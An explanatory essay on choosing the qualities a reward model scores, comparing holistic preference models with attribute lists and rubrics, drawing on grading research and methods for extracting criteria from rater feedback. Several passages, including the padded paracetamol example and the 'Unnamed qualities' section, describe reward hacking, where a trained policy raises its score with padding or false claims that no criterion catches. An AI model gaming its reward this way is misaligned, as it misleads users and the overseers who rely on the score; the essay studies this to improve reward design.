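# Choosing the qualities a reward model measures, and what happens to the ones left off the list

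## How a reward model scores an answer by listed qualities

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number rating the answer. Developers use it late in a language model's training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to the same prompt. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many thousands of prompts, the policy's answers come to have more of whatever the score measures.

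Some tasks need no reward model, since a compiler can test code and an answer key can check arithmetic. Most requests to a chatbot, such as for a cover letter or advice about a rash, have no such check. Scoring those answers requires some account of what makes an answer good, which many developers now write as a list. Some lists name broad qualities such as correctness or clarity, while others set narrow requirements such as "states the maximum dose". Choosing the items is a design problem of its own because training directly rewards only what is on the list.

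### One score for the whole answer

The older design, still common, has no list. It learns from preference pairs, each of which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label saying which of them a rater preferred. (A rater is a person who compares, scores or comments on answers to produce training data.) Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard construction. Developers take a language model and add a small output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single score, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, then links scores to choices:

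P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the pairs.

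Nobody tells the model why the rater chose A. This has an advantage, because a rater can often pick the better answer without being able to explain the choice, and a holistic judgement (one verdict on the whole answer) may take in things that nobody would have thought to list. But the score doesn't show why an answer did well or badly. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer that reads well but gets its facts wrong can score nearly the same as one that is right but leaves things out. A developer can't tell from the two scores which fault to fix.

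*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) offers some evidence on what overall ratings conceal. It analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people first reported how much seven attributes of AI answers, including factuality and safety, mattered to them, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Among answers to the same prompt, features the survey never asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, correlated with ratings at least as strongly as text measures meant to represent the seven attributes. Those text measures are crude, and the result does not show that people misreport their values, since participants who valued an attribute did favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on it. But a reward model fitted to the ratings alone cannot separate the effect of being informative from the effect of being long.

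Teachers face a version of this problem when they mark essays. A marker's overall impression of an essay can influence the mark for everything in it, which psychologists call the halo effect. According to the survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), educators introduced scoring by separate dimensions largely to counter that effect, and reward model researchers have adopted both the method and the word "rubric" from them.

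### Fixed attributes and prompt-specific rubrics

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts scoring schemes by how finely they divide quality. A scheme can give a single overall judgement, score several dimensions separately, or check a set of yes-or-no propositions. In reward models, the last two are usually separate designs.

One design scores every answer on the same set of attributes, whatever the prompt. Wang and colleagues use five: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, completeness, and fidelity to tone and context. Their model scores each from 1 to 5, and the reward is the unweighted average. HelpSteer, an earlier dataset, also has ratings on a fixed set of attributes. A developer can compare clarity scores across many unrelated prompts and see whether clarity is rising or falling. However, the attributes aren't tailored to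 each question, so the accuracy attribute doesn't specify which facts an answer about chest pain has to contain.

The other design writes a new list for each prompt. Each item, called a criterion, is a yes-or-no requirement, and the weighted list is called a rubric. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a prompt that asks a museum curator to suggest five obscure artifacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The first two criteria, tagged "hard rule", require exactly five artifacts and a different culture and period for each. Some later criteria, tagged "principle", require good organisation and no unnecessary detail. Several of these would fit almost any prompt, so a rubric can contain items that are effectively attributes, and the two designs differ in whether the list can change with the prompt.

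Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, using a reference answer for each. The model labelled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They also trained a policy on one generic list for all prompts, with items such as "response is concise". The generic list did worse, and they attribute this to its missing the requirements and typical failures of each question. That is plausible, but the difference in weighting may also have contributed, since the generic items all had equal weight while the specific ones had graded weights. The result is also weaker evidence about areas such as conversation or fiction, because the quality of an answer in medicine and science depends largely on particular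 facts.

### The judge model

A second language model, the judge model, decides whether each answer meets each criterion, because there are too many verdicts for people to make. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt during training. With 7 to 20 criteria per answer, a single pass through 20,000 prompts requires about two to six million verdicts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the judge model receives the prompt, the answer and the full rubric, and returns a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict for every criterion. A criterion with several parts counts as true only if all of them hold.

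Judge models vary widely in reliability. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidates' verdicts on medical answers with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-5 agreed with the vote on 92.6% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on only 61.9%. When Qwen3-30B-A3B disagreed, it had almost always passed a criterion that the panel rejected. Because the panel also consists of models, these figures measure agreement and only indirectly accuracy. Among the verdicts that the whole panel rejected, the mistakes fell into three groups of similar size: the judge model accepted half of a two-part requirement, credited something the answer only implied, or mistook a mention of the right topic for the specific claim.

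A better judge model makes fewer mistakes in applying the listed criteria. It doesn't help with faults the criteria don't cover, because even a judge that applies every criterion correctly has no instruction to look for them.

### From verdicts to one reward

Training needs a single number, so the verdicts have to be combined. The version in Mahmoud and colleagues gives desired properties positive weights and undesired ones negative weights, and computes

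reward = (weights of desired criteria met + absolute weights of undesired criteria avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

The result always lies between 0 and 1, which makes prompts with long and short rubrics comparable.

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol an adult can safely take, and the rubric has three desired criteria and one undesired criterion, which covers bad advice. A short answer meets the first two desired criteria and avoids the bad advice. A second answer has the same text plus a final paragraph. That paragraph gives the time to wait between doses, rephrases earlier advice, and falsely claims that paracetamol reduces swelling as well as ibuprofen does.

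| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the maximum daily dose | 5 | met | met |
| Warns that many cold remedies contain the same drug | 3 | met | met |
| Says how long to wait between doses | 2 | not met | met |
| Tells the user to double up after a missed dose | −4 | avoided | avoided |
| Reward | | 12/14 = 0.86 | 14/14 = 1.0 |

The padded answer gets a perfect score. It added something useful and deserved points for that under the rubric. The repetition and the false claim don't lower the score because no line of the table covers them.

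*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a common variant of this formula that subtracts the weights of undesired properties when they occur and divides by the positive weights alone. The variant ranks the two answers in the same order as the first formula, with 8/10 for the short one and 10/10 for the padded one. It gives a blank reply 0, whereas the first formula gives it 4/14, or 0.29, for avoiding the bad advice.

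Adding a fifth criterion to the rubric, "makes a false statement about the drug", can change the order. If its absolute weight is v, the first formula gives the short answer (12 + v)/(14 + v) and the padded answer 14/(14 + v), so the short answer ranks first when v is above 2. This assumes that the judge model recognises the false statement, which takes medical knowledge that isn't needed to spot a stated dose.

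A criterion's actual influence on the reward can also differ from its assigned weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the difference between the judge model's average score for answers that truly satisfy it and for answers that do not. The criterion's effect on the expected reward is its weight times this gain. If the judge model can barely tell whether an answer meets a criterion of weight 5, and the gain is 0.3, the criterion counts for 1.5, less than the 1.8 from a criterion of weight 2 with a gain of 0.9. A vague criterion may therefore have little influence whatever weight its designer chose. With Mistral-7B as the judge model and yes-or-no verdicts, gains varied widely, with an average of about 0.71 and a standard deviation of about 0.37. Rescaling the scores to equalise the gains does not reliably fix the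 problem. When Fan and colleagues tried it on the judge model's raw scores, even with the true labels available, the share of answer groups in fully correct order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion.

Instead of computing a weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge model the whole rubric with its importance labels and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This "implicit aggregation" gave their best results overall, but the score can't be broken down by criterion. It might also let the judge model lower the rating for a falsehood that no criterion covers, which the weighted sum cannot do, but only if the judge model detects the falsehood.

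### Unnamed qualities

An unnamed quality makes an answer better or worse but appears in no attribute or criterion of the reward. In the paracetamol example, the truth of the extra claim and the brevity of the answer are both unnamed qualities. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern in terms from information retrieval. A rubric reward mostly measures recall, the share of the wanted content that the answer contains. It measures precision, the share of the answer's content that is both correct and needed, only where a criterion covers it.

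*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a direct test of this on real rubrics. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning shifted the reward by about one point, which gives a rough measure of the noise. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by only 0.3, because no criterion forbade the test, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9. The edits involved no training, so these incentives were already present in the rubric and the way its items were summed. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured reward while the answers move away from what the reward was meant to represent. Mahmoud and colleagues observed it with incomplete rubrics, even under a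 strong judge model. They suggest that rubrics tend to lack negative criteria because a designer can list the facts an answer should contain far more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

A fixed set of attributes also has gaps. "Accuracy" covers the false claim about swelling, but none of the five attributes in Wang and colleagues directly measures harm or candour about uncertainty.

### The decisions behind a list

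The designers of every such list decide, though not always deliberately, who proposes the items, which ones to keep and what happens to the rest. Wang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, to write a candidate rubric for each of 70 preference pairs. They kept a rubric if a second model, using it, picked the answer that the label favoured, and 68 rubrics passed. A selection procedure then chose 29 of these to preserve variety of meaning, and GPT-6.1-Sol generalised the 29 into 25 criteria under the five attributes. Variety is a reasonable goal for a short list, but it is not the same as importance to the people who will read the answers. A quality that mattered in none of the 70 pairs was also unlikely to be proposed at all.

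The reward is the average of five scores, so every other quality has a weight of zero. Qualities left off the list may still affect the scores, because the scores are computed from the internal representation of a network that first learned from about 95,000 preference pairs. Omitted qualities can't affect the reward in this way when a judge model scores each criterion of a rubric separately.

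## Whether any finite list can capture what makes an answer good

A designer who finds a quality missing from a reward can add it to the list. Long before anyone trained a language model, university teachers argued over whether such a list could ever be complete, because they too had to choose between marking by separate criteria (analytic grading) and giving one overall mark (holistic grading).

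### The case against preset criteria

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, wrote about open tasks such as essays, design projects and clinical consultations. These tasks have no single correct answer, and very different pieces of work can deserve the same grade. Many requests to a chatbot are similar. Sadler starts by distinguishing "quality", meaning how good a work is as a whole, from "a quality", meaning one property of it, such as coherence. Analytic grading scores the properties and computes overall quality from those scores, and Sadler doubts that this works in general.

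Sadler's central claim is that grading holistically and grading against a list of criteria would give many works different grades even if graders never made a mistake, because holistic graders can consider features that aren't on the list. If he is right, better training for graders wouldn't close the gap.

He exempts tasks whose criteria cover everything that matters in an answer. For example, students might have to devise a method for solving a type of problem, with marks for whether it works, how much time and other overhead it needs, and how well it handles difficult cases. Those criteria are complete if nothing else about the method has value. A program that only has to pass its tests and run quickly comes close to this, but an explanation of the program for a beginner does not.

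Sadler supports the claim with six observations about how graders behave, which he refined in conversations with academics:

1. Graders rarely work through the criteria one at a time. They form a view of the whole while noticing particular strengths and faults, and fill in the criterion scores afterwards. Some beginners settle the total first and then divide it among the categories.
2. Overall and criterion-by-criterion judgements come apart. A work that seems brilliant may not be outstanding on every criterion, and one that does well on every criterion may seem mediocre. Many graders then adjust the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves.
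3. Sometimes a grader can't explain the discrepancy. At other times the cause is a definite criterion that isn't on the list, and the grader may not use it, because publishing the list amounted to a promise that nothing else would count.
4. Criteria that looked separate on paper blur together during marking. After scoring the first few, a grader may find little left for the others to describe.
5. Teachers use different lists for the same kind of work and seldom ask whether those lists would lead to the same grades.
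6. Graders often agree on the overall grade while disagreeing substantially about the separate criteria.

The observations come without counts, so they show that these things happen but not how often. They also don't show whether the scores or the overall impression is wrong when the two conflict, so a grader who adjusts the scores to fit the impression may be making the grade better or worse. Sadler thinks holistic grading could be truer because it can take in more, but he lists several things it can take in that should not count, including the standard of the essays marked just before, what the grader knows of the student's personality, and bias over race or gender. He expects judgements on single criteria to suffer from some of the same faults, and he concludes only that holistic grading deserves further study.

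### The case for adding up

Dawes (1979) defended weighted lists in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. A linear model is a weighted sum, like a rubric's reward, and Dawes called it "improper" if nobody had chosen the weights to fit the outcome best. The weights might all be equal, or even random apart from having the right sign. He reviewed evidence that improper models often predict better than experts do.

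One of his cases is graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's average rating of students had a correlation of only 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of them. An equally weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48. The committee's figure comes from just 23 students, but the same pattern appeared at the University of Illinois, where 80 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten measures. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, while randomly weighted sums of the measures averaged 0.51 and the equally weighted sum reached 0.60.

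Dawes's explanation is that people are good at picking out relevant factors and bad at combining them. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients and also rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a statistical model using the features they had coded did predict survival.

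He also describes a decision with no outcome to predict. Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Two researchers asked the policymakers what mattered and arrived at three dimensions: the power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each, and the researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that did better than the existing one on stopping power and injury, and the city council accepted it. This resembles designing a reward, since one group decides what counts and another judges how much of it each candidate has. But the council's acceptance doesn't show that the three dimensions covered everything that mattered.

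### How much of the objection this answers

The research does weaken one of Sadler's objections, that adding up scores ignores interactions, where two qualities together are worth more or less than their separate scores suggest. One experiment in Dawes's review used an outcome made entirely of interactions. Each ellipse in a set had the value ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, eccentricity and greyness. People who learned the right value after every trial made estimates that correlated 0.84 with the true values, while an equally weighted sum of the three qualities correlated 0.97.

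The sum correlates well with the true value because increasing any one property always raises that value. But an ellipse with property scores of 4, 1 and 1 has the same sum as one with 2, 2 and 2, even though their true values are 9 and 12. Such errors only slightly lower the correlation across a fixed set of ellipses. They could matter more in training, where the policy changes its answers in response to the score and may settle on whichever combination is easiest to produce.

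Leaving out a factor is worse than weighting it poorly. Suppose true quality is the sum of two uncorrelated factors that vary equally. A score that gives one factor double weight still has a 0.95 correlation with true quality, while a score that leaves one out has a correlation of only 0.71. Dawes's evidence covers cases where the expert and the formula use the same inputs, and he says the formula cannot replace the expert in deciding what to look for. His defence therefore assumes the right factors are on the list, an assumption Sadler disputes.

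People also seem worse at listing what matters to them than Dawes's summary suggests. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school, then tick the relevant items on a master list of 28. The 62 students in the analysis ticked 13.6 items on average, including 7.6 they had not written down. In a later experiment, 28 students who were actually choosing a summer internship had a week to think, but still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the missed objectives almost as important as their own, at 6.8 against 7.4 on a nine-point scale. A ready-made list may tempt people to tick too many items, but an irrelevant objective that the researchers added to the rating task scored only 2.9.

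These findings are compatible with Dawes's if people recognise relevant factors more easily than they recall them. The judges in his studies mostly worked from measures already in front of them, whereas the designer of a reward often has to come up with them unaided. Prompting helps somewhat. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), people produced longer lists of no lower quality when they saw category names, or when the researchers challenged them to do better and warned that important objectives were missing.

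Sadler knew of the research on formulas and gave three reasons why it doesn't carry over to grading. Criteria such as originality are not measured quantities, teachers choose criteria and weights at their own discretion, and there is no independent outcome to check the grade against. The lack of an outcome matters most for reward models. Later faculty ratings could expose a bad admissions formula, but an essay grade can usually be compared only with another person's judgement. Designers commonly test a reward model by its agreement with raters' preference pairs, which can show that a list imitates the raters but not that it improves on them.

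### What studies of marking have found

*Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics*, by Tomas, Whitt and colleagues (2019), reports that reviews of research on rubrics in education have not found either holistic or analytic marking better for reliability, validity or learning. The study itself tried to infer how much weight markers give each criterion when they mark holistically. Markers in a science department at a British university gave 3,436 exam essays an overall mark, as they always had, and also rated each essay from "fail" to "excellent" on seven criteria. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the mark from these ratings. They then compared each criterion's contribution to the prediction with the weight that a team of three staff thought appropriate.

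| Criteria | Year 2: staff view | Year 2: from marks | Year 3: staff view | Year 3: from marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical thinking | 50% | 32% | 60% | 31% |
| Knowledge and understanding | 45% | 51% | 35% | 52% |
| Writing and citation | 5% | 17% | 5% | 17% |

The staff expected critical thinking to count for more in the later year, but its share hardly changed. Two writing criteria that they had given zero weight accounted for 9% between them. The department later replaced holistic marking with analytic marking.

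These percentages are rough, because several criteria were highly correlated, which makes it hard to divide the credit between them, and some markers may have chosen the levels to fit the overall mark, as in Sadler's first observation. The study still gives reason to doubt that holistic marks reflect a department's stated priorities. It doesn't test Sadler's main claim, because the shares add up to 100% by construction and so can't show how much of the mark came from outside the seven criteria.

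The total score from a published list of criteria can mislead even though the weights are visible. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analyses the scores that three undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave 30 argumentative essays, using 16 criteria totalling 100 points. School students wrote six of the essays, and four language models, including GPT-4o, wrote the other 24. The models averaged 71.79 points and the students 53.44, a gap of 18.35. Spelling norms and a register suited to the genre accounted for 8.19 points (44.7%) of the gap. The models' essays received full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70. The students had the highest average for creative content and natural Korean phrasing, and tied for the highest on creative expression.

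The weights contributed to this result. The rubric gave half its points to expression, whereas the national framework the readers drew on gives it 10 out of 45. But the models stayed ahead under the other weightings Park and Han tried, so the weights don't account for the whole lead.

The readers also agreed more on some criteria than on others. On a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement, their averaged scores reached 0.82 for the total but only 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. Sadler had noted that adding up scores can produce agreement on totals even when graders disagree about the parts. A designer who kept only the criteria that readers score consistently would probably drop the qualities on which the students did best.

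The sample is small, and nobody had validated the rubric. The readers helped write it after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. They gave no separate overall grade, so the results don't show whether they thought the models' essays were better as a whole.

### When a language model does the grading

The argument about combining factors has returned with judge models. Malaquias (2026), in *Prosa*, argues that a single overall score forces the judge to combine many dimensions at once, while a verdict on one criterion is simpler to obtain. Overall scores from judge models are also unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when each judge model scored the same answer ten times, at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the model's most frequent score for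 that answer, and the scores bunched near the top of the scale.

Choosing between two answers avoids the bunching, but a model can pick the right answer without a sound reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judge models' explanations with critiques written by people. When the models picked the right answer, the explanation was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in 2025. A person who gives a poor reason for the right verdict may know more than they can express, but a model with only two options may have guessed.

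Splitting up the judgement doesn't always help, however. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) reports a test in which four judge models decided whether a reference text supported an answer, either by giving one verdict on the whole answer or by checking it piece by piece. On a question set called ASQA, the single verdict was more accurate for all four models, by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points, and the difference was concentrated in partly supported answers. On another set, TruthfulQA, the piece-by-piece method did better. The test covered only factual support, so its results are relevant to how to apply a known standard but don't settle whether a list of standards is complete.

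### Too short, wrongly weighted, or beyond words

The objection that a list can't capture quality combines three claims, and each calls for a different remedy.

The list may be too short. Published rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler collected more than 50 from published lists and could have added more. A rubric written for one prompt reduces this problem because it has to cover only what matters for that prompt. Comprehensive coverage is one of Gunjal and colleagues' aims, and *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes instructions to make the criteria "Collectively Exhaustive". But a rubric can still miss things that make an answer worse, as with the padded paracetamol answer.

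Sadler proposes a strict test of coverage that designers could borrow. They would look for outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, and for work that is strong on every criterion but still not good. A list has sufficient coverage only if they find neither. The padded answer met every criterion and still wasn't good, so that one example is enough for its rubric to fail the test.

The weights may also be wrong for the case at hand. Brevity matters more in advice to someone whose kitchen is on fire than in a history lesson. Prompt-specific rubrics address this, since each prompt can have its own weights, but they don't cover cases where the right weight depends on the answer itself. Sadler's examples include a work so outstanding in one respect that a grader overlooks its other faults, and an essay that barely addresses the set task. Polish should earn that essay nothing, but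 a weighted sum lets it compensate for neglecting the task.

A designer can handle some of these cases by changing the formula, such as by requiring a minimum level on certain criteria before any others count. A designer can also write the relationship into the list. The instructions in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) call for criteria on whether the parts of an answer connect and whether later parts build on earlier ones. This captures only the relationships somebody has thought of. Even six criteria allow 15 pairwise interactions and more than 40 larger ones, so nobody is likely to write them all down.

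Some qualities may be impossible to put into words. Sadler draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and cannot fully state. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that, for creative writing by language models, no set of scores on separate items can reconstruct the judgement that a work is right as a whole. If so, prompt-specific rubrics don't help, because they too consist of written criteria.

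No one knows how much of an answer's quality people can recognise but not put into words, though it is probably less for medical advice than for poetry. The share of raters' choices that named features fail to predict gives only a rough upper limit, because it also includes noise and qualities that someone could have named. The amount can shrink as people find words for more of what they recognise. Until they do, preference pairs remain a way to bring such qualities into a reward.

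## Drawing the list from what raters say and choose

Raters already supply the preference pairs that train most reward models, and some also write comments on the answers. A designer can draw the list of qualities from either their choices or their comments. Raters name qualities directly in comments, but only the ones they think to mention. Their choices may reflect qualities they never put into words, but somebody then has to work out which of the many differences between two answers mattered.

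### Mining written comments

Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) start from raters' written comments in *RLBFF* (Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback). They use a public dataset of 40,821 samples, each with a prompt and two answers. More than 7,000 raters had written the comments, up to three per answer and typically 50 to 250 words each.

A language model, DeepSeek V3, read each comment and listed the "principles" on which the rater had judged the answer. For each principle, it had to quote the supporting passage and mark whether the answer satisfied it (yes, no or partially). For example, one rater praised corrected code but wanted an inline comment at the changed line, which the model recorded as "includes inline comments: no". The researchers gave the model no sample principles because, in early trials, the samples had heavily skewed the ones it listed.

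The researchers then dropped the 2.2% of principles whose quotation didn't plausibly come from the comment. They also dropped "helpfulness" (4.5%) because it was a verdict on the whole answer. Finally, they dropped partial verdicts (13.8%) because what one rater means by "partially" may differ from what another means.

The last filter removed far more. It kept a principle only if every other rater of the same answer had raised a similar one. Similarity was measured with an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers, and had to be above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. This cut the principles from about 1.2 million to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that matched across raters. These contained 1,414 distinct wordings, with clarity, accuracy and relevance the most common themes. Three volunteers checked 126 examples against the original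 comments, and their majority verdict supported the extracted principle in 88.9% of cases.

### A flaw that only one rater noticed

Suppose three raters comment on the padded paracetamol answer, which falsely claimed that the drug reduces swelling as well as ibuprofen does. All three find it clear. One also says it is complete, another says it is too long, and the third, a pharmacist, says the claim about swelling is wrong. The agreement filter keeps only "clarity: yes", so the answer enters the training data as a good example, without the pharmacist's objection.

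The filter also exaggerates differences in how often raters mention a quality. If each of three raters independently mentions it with probability p, all three mention it with probability p³. A quality that 80% of raters would mention passes the filter for 51% of answers, while one that 20% would mention passes for 0.8%, so a fourfold difference in mentions becomes a 64-fold difference in the data. Real raters aren't independent, since everyone notices a glaring fault, but that doesn't make faults that take expertise to see any more likely to pass.

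Wang and colleagues deliberately made the filter "high-precision and low-recall" because it can't distinguish one rater's whim from a point only an expert noticed. When they lowered the similarity requirement to 0.7, the data nearly tripled to 95,000 principles, but the resulting reward model chose the better answer less often on JudgeBench, a test set of answer pairs (72.3% against 76.3%). Raising the requirement to 0.9 also lowered accuracy, to 73.7%. However, JudgeBench and RM-Bench, the other test set they used, mostly concern correctness, so the comparison can't show whether the discarded principles included other qualities worth keeping.

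The trained reward model takes a prompt, an answer and a principle, and its score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Training a policy on this reward model raised the policy's result on a benchmark of hard user requests from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% for an ordinary preference-based reward model. During that training, the reward model scored each sample's answers only on the principle attached to that sample, and its input named no other quality.

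A developer can add a principle to the list later without retraining the model. But a score for a named principle may not measure what the name suggests. The researchers used the principle "ethical compliance" for JudgeBench's reasoning questions, and the model picked the correct answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 69.4% for "accuracy of information". Someone who adds a principle should check that the score responds to the quality it names.

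### Asking a language model to explain the choices

A rater's choice between two answers doesn't name the quality behind it. One way to get a name is to show a language model the pair and the rater's choice, and ask it for the reason. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method based on this idea. A constitution is a list of principles that a model follows when it judges answers. Developers normally write the constitution first and use it to label pairs. This method instead starts with existing labels and searches for a list of at most n principles that best lets a model reproduce them.

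The method has five steps. A model proposes principles for each pair of answers, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar proposals, then keeps one at random from each group. A model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for the first answer, the second, or "not relevant". The researchers discard principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that are relevant to less than 10% of pairs, then rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

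This ranking favours common qualities over decisive ones. Over 100 pairs, a principle that applies to 80 and is right 60% of the time scores 16 (48 right minus 32 wrong). One that applies to 12 and is always right scores 12. A principle about a rare but serious danger might apply to only two pairs in 100, so the 10% rule would remove it before the ranking.

The method can recover preferences that the model doesn't share. Findeis and colleagues took human-labelled pairs and reversed every label, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels by default, and with 66% when given a constitution derived from 65 other pairs. On the original labels, a constitution gave no improvement, since GPT-4o already largely agreed with the raters. When the model and raters already agree, a list may reproduce the labels because of the model's own preferences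 rather than the list's contents.

The candidate rubrics for Multi-Head ProbeRM, a reward model by a different Wang and colleagues, went through a similar test. If a rubric didn't lead the judge model to the labelled answer, the model that wrote it could revise it, with up to ten attempts in all. This test was lenient, because a judge model guessing at random would pass a rubric within ten attempts 99.9% of the time. The 68 successes out of 70 are therefore weak evidence that the rubrics captured the raters' reasons.

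The sample was also small. A quality that decides 1% of choices has a 49% chance of deciding none of 70 random pairs, compared with about 3% for a quality that decides 5%. The researchers took all 70 pairs from the general-purpose part of their source, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Of their 25 final criteria, one mentions uncertainty and none is devoted to harm.

Scoring by named attributes did not make the model worse at predicting choices. Its larger version averaged 68.1% over four test sets, against 67.0% for a version trained to predict only the average of the five scores. But some attribute scores respond more strongly than others to flaws in an answer. The researchers had 200 good answers edited to damage one attribute at a time. Damage to clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.93 points on the five-point scale, while damage to accuracy lowered the accuracy score by only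 0.15. The edits may have differed in severity, but equal weights still don't guarantee that a factual error lowers the overall score as much as a muddled paragraph does. The clarity edits also lowered the score for compliance with instructions by 0.86, similar to how Sadler saw supposedly separate criteria blur together in marking.

### Starting from the differences between answers

A language model asked to explain a choice between two answers tends to give familiar reasons. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues instead start by looking for how paired answers differ, then test which differences predict the choice.

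They first turn each answer into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. The result reflects how the two answers differ, but nobody can read it. They then simplify it with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a short list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Each dataset has 32 features, and on average only four are active for a pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that B does.

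Next, a language model looks at five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". To check the description, a second model reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits it better. The researchers keep the description only if these judgements correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed.

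The last step fits a regression to the raters' choices:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ))

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in length, and α is a constant. The coefficient β shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice between answers of equal length. Controlling for length matters because raters often favour longer answers, and many other features correlate with length.

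Movva and colleagues compared their method with an older one, Inverse Constitutional AI, on five datasets, taking ten features per dataset from each method. Of their 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 for the older method. The older method tended to produce broad principles, such as answering with "creativity and clarity", and it missed some large effects, including a preference for unsafe answers in one dataset. But 21 of its principles remained significant when the researchers put both lists into one regression, so a designer could reasonably use both methods.

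### How much the features account for

To measure coverage, the researchers predicted choices from the features alone and compared these predictions with those of a black-box reward model trained on the same data. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair in which A won than to a random pair in which A lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

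The comparison covers five datasets. LMArena is a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. HH-RLHF contains comparisons that Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant. The raters in PRISM and Community Alignment talked with language models about values. The Reddit data pairs comments on the same post, where one has at least twice as many upvotes as the other.

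| Dataset | AUC, features | AUC, reward model | Share of the gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

On average, a few features per pair provide about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. That is a large share for so short a list, but it varies widely. On HH-RLHF, most of the shortfall arises before the autoencoder is applied, because even the full embeddings reach only 0.647. The researchers suggest that the missing information may concern how well an answer fits its prompt, including whether it is correct.

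Correctness is a large omission. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is true. A designer who took the list straight from this method would probably leave out correctness, even if raters cared about it most. The 67% is also a share of what one reward model could predict about raters' choices, and raters can choose badly.

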